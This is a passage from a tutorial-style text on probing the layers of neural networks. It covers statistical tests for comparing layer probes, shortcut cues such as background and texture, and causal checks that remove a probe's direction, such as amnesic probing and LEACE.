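If the scores are near a ceiling, a harder task should lower them and may separate them. The simplest option is a harder pair of classes, such as cats and dogs instead of ships and frogs. A broader category also works. *Probe DNN*, a tutorial for the DNNBrain software toolkit, probes AlexNet, an early large image classifier, for whether the main object in each of about 4,900 photographs is animate. Accuracy rose with depth through the convolutional layers, and the ReLUs raised it further. Some of that rise may come from the method, which kept only 100 principal components of every layer and so discarded far more of the early layers than of the late ones.

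Adding noise is another way to separate layers that score almost the same. Suppose two layers have D = 0.1 and D = 0.01, so their probes differ by less than 0.1 points, and added noise triples the spread within classes at both. D then grows ninefold, to 0.9 and 0.09, and the Gaussian formula gives accuracies of 85% and almost 100%. Real layers won't respond so evenly, because each one changes the noise it receives. Fiorentinos, in *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, added strong Gaussian noise to brain scans and found that probe accuracy in VGG16 and VGG19 still rose with depth until it was nearly perfect. Accuracy had also risen and then levelled off without the noise, so noise doesn't always change the shape of the curve.

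Noise in the pictures also changes what the score measures. A late layer may do better on noisy pictures either because it separates the classes more widely or because its filters average the noise away, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Training the probes on fewer pictures can also produce a gap between layers, but narrow layers have an advantage with few pictures even when the best boundaries are equally good. Repeating the test on the untrained network shows how much of the gap comes from width. If the late layer leads by 10 points with 100 training pictures in the trained network and by 9 in the untrained one, training the network explains little of the gap.

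### Counting the disagreements

The experimenter may also see a flat curve because she has too few test pictures to see anything else. With 1,000 pictures and an accuracy of 98%, the standard error is

√(0.98 × 0.02/1,000) = 0.0044,

or 0.44 points. If she tested two layers on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.63 points, and she would usually miss a real difference of 1 point.

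Testing both layers on the same pictures helps, because most pictures then say nothing about which layer is better. Suppose the results are:

| | Late probe right | Late probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early probe right | 972 | 4 |
| Early probe wrong | 12 | 12 |

The late probe scores 98.4% and the early one 97.6%. The difference comes entirely from the 16 pictures that only one probe gets right. If the layers were equally good, each of these pictures would be a fair coin toss. The chance of 4 or fewer heads in 16 tosses is 2,517/65,536, or 3.8%. Doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives p ≈ 0.08, which is the result of the exact McNemar test. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of pictures would give p ≈ 0.20.

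A p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence, and a single picture can change it considerably. If the 16 pictures had split 13 to 3 instead of 12 to 4, p would be 0.02. With 2,000 test pictures and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 8 and p would be 0.007. Three layers also make three pairs to compare, so there are three chances of a false alarm instead of one. A simple correction is to require p below 0.017 instead of 0.05.

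Comparing cross-entropy picture by picture uses all 1,000 pictures instead of 16, so it can often detect a difference that accuracy misses. However, a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

### One network or many

McNemar's test applies to one trained network. Retraining from a different random start, or seed, gives different weights and possibly a different curve. In Waagen and colleagues' five CIFAR-10 networks, training raised the tree score after the fourth ReLU by 0.128, 0.098, 0.190, 0.011 and 0.106. Someone who had trained only the fourth network would have reported no significant gain there.

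To draw a conclusion about the architecture, the experimenter should compute the difference between layers within each network and then check how much that difference varies across networks. Suppose the late probe's score minus the early probe's is 0.8, 0.1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4 points in five networks. The average is 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.19. With only five networks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.2 to 0.8 points.

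Five seeds are also too few for some tests. Even if the late probe scored higher in all five networks, a test that counted only which probe scored higher would give p = 2/32 = 0.06. Getting below 0.05 would take six out of six. More seeds also don't make up for a small test set, because anything unusual about the same 1,000 pictures affects the scores of all five networks.

### Showing that two layers are equal

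A large p-value doesn't show that two layers are the same. Waagen and colleagues give this warning but don't always follow it. They concluded that the random layers of their untrained networks preserved the separation between classes, because most changes from one layer to the next were not significant. But at the last pooling step on CIFAR-10, the average score rose in all five networks, by 0.038 to 0.054, with p-values from 0.06 to 0.21. When shuffling, they also seem to have ignored that the same pairs of classes appear before and after each layer, which would make small changes harder to detect.

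An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the layers differ by more than a negligible amount. The experimenter decides in advance on the largest difference she would count as negligible, say 1 point. She then tests whether she can rule out a larger difference in either direction, in favour of the late layer or the early one. If she can rule out both at the 5% level, the layers are equivalent within that limit. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −1 and 1.

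With the 12-to-4 split, the difference is 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.40, and the 90% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5. She can't call the layers equivalent or, at p = 0.08, confidently call them different. If the split were 8 to 8, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.7, and she could call the layers equivalent.

A limit of 1 point may be too generous, because at 98% accuracy 1 point is half of all the mistakes. With a limit of 0.5 points, even the 8-to-8 split would fail. If the probes disagreed on 1.6% of pictures and had equal scores, she would need more than 1,700 test pictures to pass, and more if the scores differed.

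## Information that is present but that the network does not use

Alain and Bengio built a handwritten-digit classifier with 128 dense layers of 128 units each, which they expected to fail because it was too deep for ordinary training. They then made it trainable by adding a long skip connection that bypassed the first half of the layers. They guessed that the second half would become useful first, and wondered whether the first half would follow. Probes showed that it didn't, at least during the first 2,000 training steps. The skipped layers had nonzero weights but passed on no useful signal, which couldn't be detected from the falling loss.

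The skipped layers stood out because the probes could not predict the label from their outputs. The probes would not have identified layers that held information about the label but had no effect on the network's answer. For example, if the skipped layers had passed on a perfect copy of the image, and the layer where the two paths meet had given that copy a weight of zero, the probes would have done well throughout the skipped half even though the network used none of it.

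Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- A probe can read the label at a layer.
- The network's later layers depend on what the probe reads.
- The early and late probes read the same evidence.

A probe's score is evidence only that the label can be read from a layer's values. The example network has no skip connections, so everything its output depends on must pass through every layer, but a layer can also hold evidence that the output doesn't depend on. If one of the 32 late values were 1 for every lion and 0 for everything else, a probe could reach 100% from that value alone, even if the network's final weighted sum gave it a weight of zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes such information as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing.

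### Cows on grass and camels on sand

Suppose the example network learns to tell cows from camels, and that 98% of the cows stand on grass and 98% of the camels on sand. The pictures are greyscale, so the grass appears dark and the sand light. A linear probe on the early layer can score 98% by using the background alone. Suppose the late probe uses the animal's shape instead, and is right on 98% of pictures whatever the background. The layer curve is then flat even though the two probes use different evidence.

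The experimenter can find this out by pasting the cows onto sand and the camels onto grass, then testing both probes again without refitting them.

| Test pictures | Early probe, reading background | Late probe, reading shape |
|---|---|---|
| Usual backgrounds | 98% | 98% |
| Random backgrounds | 50% | 98% |
| Swapped backgrounds | 0% | 98% |

Shape may be readable at the early layer even though the early probe scored 0%, because that probe learned from pictures in which the background was almost always enough to identify the class. If a new early probe, fitted to pictures with random backgrounds, scored well, shape would be readable there too. The late probe's 98% shows that shape is readable at the late layer, but not that the network uses it. To test that, the experimenter has to run the network itself on the swapped pictures.

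Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured how much the probe's training pictures matter. They overlaid CIFAR-10 photographs with ten textures, one for each class, and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then fitted probes to raw pixels and to the outputs of six frozen image networks. These are the averages:

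| Training pictures with matching texture | Accuracy on test pictures with the same share of matches | Accuracy when texture and object conflict | Share of conflicts where the probe chose the texture's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

Every row used the same frozen networks, so a probe can switch from using object information to using texture information without any change in the representation. Its ordinary test score goes up when it switches.

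### Which cue a trained network uses

Whole networks can also reach similar scores by using different evidence. Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to recognise four shapes, each usually paired with its own texture. It scored 89.4% on pictures whose texture matched the shape and 5.6% on pictures whose texture conflicted with it. A network first trained on random textures scored 87.7% and 81.2% respectively.

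In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images that each combined one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Each network learned to classify one of these features while the other two varied independently. Linear probes could still read the two irrelevant features from the upper layers at better than chance, though usually less well than before training.

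When two features predicted the label equally well, one was always much easier to decode from the network after training. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in untrained networks. The less decodable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to decode after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

A network can also rely on an easy cue more than on a harder one that is more reliable. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each list held a cue that a linear layer could extract, and the other half held one that required a nonlinear computation. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when the easy cue matched only 80% of the time. Probes could read the easy cue fairly well even when it was useless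 for the task, but they could read the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it. This suggests that a probe's success is weakest as evidence that the network uses a cue when the cue is simple, like background brightness.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment close to the cow-and-camel example, in which ResNet18 was trained to sort birds into two classes on land or water backgrounds. The bird was always a 99% reliable cue. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where the background agreed with the bird and fell on pictures where it didn't. Both effects were much larger than for a statistically ideal classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour reduced them.

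In experiments on artificial data, networks with ReLUs relied more on whichever cue was larger in the input, but linear models showed little of this bias. A linear probe on a layer could therefore rely on a different cue than the network's later layers do.

The clearest case in photographs of a cue that probes can read but the network makes little use of comes from pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced these pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and found that convolutional networks usually classified them by texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, fitted probes to AlexNet's representations of such pictures, which came from 16 classes. In the convolutional layers, probes identified the shape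 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. AlexNet's answers matched the shape on 19.3% of the pictures and the texture on 32.1%. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on these pictures and AlexNet wasn't, but that can't easily explain why the probes did better on shape while AlexNet's answers matched texture more often.

Researchers disagree about where shape becomes readable. In AlexNet, probes could already read shape from the convolutional layers, and their accuracy fell through the dense layers. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Shape or Texture* that convolutional networks encode most shape information in their last few layers. The assumption that early layers supply background and late layers supply shape therefore needs testing in each network.

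Researchers also dispute whether these networks prefer texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the conflict pictures spread texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. It instead suppresses one cue at a time in ordinary pictures and measures the loss of accuracy, and in this test shape seemed to matter more. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that such losses also depend on how much each operation damages the picture. They measured the damage by how much the ratio of between-class to within-class variation fell in a fixed set of hand-designed features. When the damage was similar, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from distorting the shape.

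Swapping the backgrounds in pictures of cows and camels shows which cue the network follows when the animal and the background indicate different classes, but not how much it depends on each cue in ordinary pictures.

### Comparing mistakes picture by picture

An experimenter without swapped pictures can compare the probe's mistakes with the network's. Suppose the early probe gets 30 of 1,000 test pictures wrong and the network gets 20 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on an average of 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.6 pictures. They would share three or more mistakes only about 2% of the time, and the most they could share is 20. Their rate of agreement across all the pictures is much less useful, because it would be about 95% even if their mistakes were unrelated.

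If the early probe uses the background, most of its mistakes will be on pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass. If the network uses shape, it will classify most of those pictures correctly.

The probe and the network can share many mistakes without using the same evidence, because some pictures are hard for any classifier. Also, if 10 of the 1,000 labels were wrong and both recognised those animals correctly, they would share 10 "mistakes" even if they used different evidence. The experimenter should correct such labels first. She can also compare how many mistakes the network shares with an unrelated classifier, such as a probe on the pixels.

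An early probe and the network may share few mistakes even if they use the same evidence, because a probe trained on too few pictures for its size may fit that evidence poorly. Training a second early probe on different pictures helps to check this. If each early probe makes 30 mistakes, and they share 25 with each other but only one with the network, poor fitting is an unlikely explanation.

### Removing what the probe reads

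Error overlap is still only a correlation. To test whether the later layers depend on what the probe reads, the experimenter has to change it. Let u be the probe's weights scaled to length 1, and let μ be the average representation. She replaces each picture's representation h with

h′ = h − [u·(h − μ)]u,

which gives every picture the same value of u·h, so the probe gives them all the same answer. She then runs the later layers on h′ and measures the network's accuracy. As a control, she does the same with random directions. If removing the probe's direction costs 15 points and removing a random one costs 0.2, the later layers probably depend on the probe's direction.

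At the late layer of the example network, the effect of removing the component along u can be calculated from the weights. The output before the logistic function is z = v·h + b, so the removal changes z by −(v·u)[u·(h − μ)]. If u is at right angles to v, z stays the same, however well u predicts the label.

Removing a random direction can be too weak a control. In the early layer, a random direction contains on average only 1/2,048 of the variance, so removing almost any high-variance direction would do more damage. A fairer control uses random directions that remove about as much variance as the direction being tested.

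Researchers developed these tests mainly on language models. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, first showed why the tests were needed. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. Probes on the simplest network still told past from present with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% after training on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the word representations the network started with. In a separate comparison, starting from random representations lowered the probe's accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

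In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. They fitted a linear probe, removed the directions it used, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Before the removal, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

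| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed, out of 768 | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase (yes or no) | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect where a phrase started, but removing that information did no harm. Part of speech clearly mattered. The last row is hard to interpret, because removing 738 of 768 directions ruins the model whichever ones they are. The result also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing the phrase-start information lowered its score by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for removing random directions.

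Recent studies of other models also found that readable information often has little effect. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that linear probes could read many task variables in a puzzle-solving network, but removing the corresponding features often had about as little effect as random controls. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, which handles text and images. A probe along one direction identified a broad region of 16 early layers, but changing the activity along that direction had its largest effect at one of them.

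Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, then transplanted its internal activity from one picture to another. The network keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the picture, plus a summary list from which it computes the answer. In the final layers, probes on patches containing a shape predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches' lists no longer changed the answer. At the very last layer, this follows from the design, since only the summary list feeds the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same kind of patch did poorly, but transplanting its list could change the network's answer from 1 to 2.

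A low probe score doesn't rule out that the network uses the information. However, the probes had only about 750 training pictures, so poor fitting may explain some of the low scores. All the results also come from one trained network.

### When removal misleads

Removing a direction can create activity that no picture would produce. Suppose two ReLU outputs have a mean of (1, 1) across pictures, and one picture gives (0, 3). Removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 by the formula above changes this picture's values to (−0.5, 2.5), but a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The later layers might then fail because their input is abnormal, even if they did not use the removed information.

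One precaution is to choose the replacement value carefully. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) removes misleading marks from an image classifier's representations by setting the mark's direction to its average over pictures without the mark, which leaves those pictures almost unchanged. Elazar and colleagues instead checked for damage by giving BERT the removed property back as an extra input and retraining its output layer. For part of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the removal had not destroyed much else that BERT needed. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%.

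Another option is to borrow activity from a matched picture. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, run a classifier on a picture with and without a cue, such as a background. At one layer, they replace the activity at the cue's location with activity from the picture without it. They then compute

W = (original score − score after replacement)/(original score − score without the cue),

where each score is the network's output for the class it originally chose. If removing the grass from a picture lowers the "cow" score from 4 to 1, and replacing the activity at one layer lowers it to 1.6, then W = 2.4/3 = 0.8. In their experiments, W stayed high in earlier layers and collapsed later, after the cue's effects had spread to other locations. A low W at a late layer therefore doesn't mean that the network has stopped using the background. This method avoids artificial values, but it can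 still combine parts of two pictures in a way that no single picture would.

Removal can also leave the information behind. In the correlated-noise example, the logistic probe's weights are proportional to (1, −0.99). After the experimenter removes that direction, a new linear probe still gets 69%. *LEACE* (2023) describes a method that removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the representation as little as possible. For a yes-or-no label it computes

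r(x) = x − σσᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)/(σᵀΣ⁻¹σ),

where σ is the covariance between the representation and the label, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation. Here it turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.99x₂, x₂), which has the same distribution in both classes.

Elazar and colleagues' repeated removal would have to remove two directions from this layer, which has only two dimensions. If the layer output u = x₁ − 0.99x₂ and v = x₂ instead, removing one direction would be enough. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) makes the general point that the number of directions removed doesn't measure how widely a network spreads a property.

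Removing all linear information can leave nonlinear information behind. In the three-point example, x has no covariance with the label, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but the next layer's two ReLUs make the label perfectly readable, and the network's answer may depend entirely on this information. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a similar result. LEACE lowered a linear probe's R² for a measure of spatial extent from 0.903 to about 0, while the same procedure with shuffled labels left it at 0.902. Within one further step of the network, the measure was almost as readable as before.

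After removing label information from a layer, experimenters should fit new probes, including nonlinear ones, at that layer and later ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) did this in a language model and found that the label was still readable, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00 at one layer. The paper therefore drew no conclusion from the removal's lack of effect on behaviour.

A probe's direction can also pick up features other than the one it was trained to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, removing the direction deletes the feature that the main task needs and leaves the probe's intended feature intact. For example, a probe for grass might partly rely on the cow's shape, because cows and grass usually appear together. Removing its direction could then lower the network's accuracy even if the network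 never used the grass. Training the probe on pictures in which background and animal vary independently reduces this risk.

Finally, the network may hold the same information in more than one place. If two values each identify a cow and the next layer needs only one of them, removing either one does not change accuracy, but removing both lowers it to 50%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) switched off one unit in a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, and overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, though accuracy on some classes fell more than on others. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), which removed up to half the units in a layer, also suggests that accuracy on a class may fall little because the network represents that class redundantly.

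LEACE removes copies of the label information within a layer if a linear probe can read them. For information that reappears in later layers, *LEACE* proposes erasing it at every layer. Each erasure changes the input to the layers above, so the experimenter should fit the next one to the changed representations rather than the original ones. Copies that only a nonlinear probe can read may remain.
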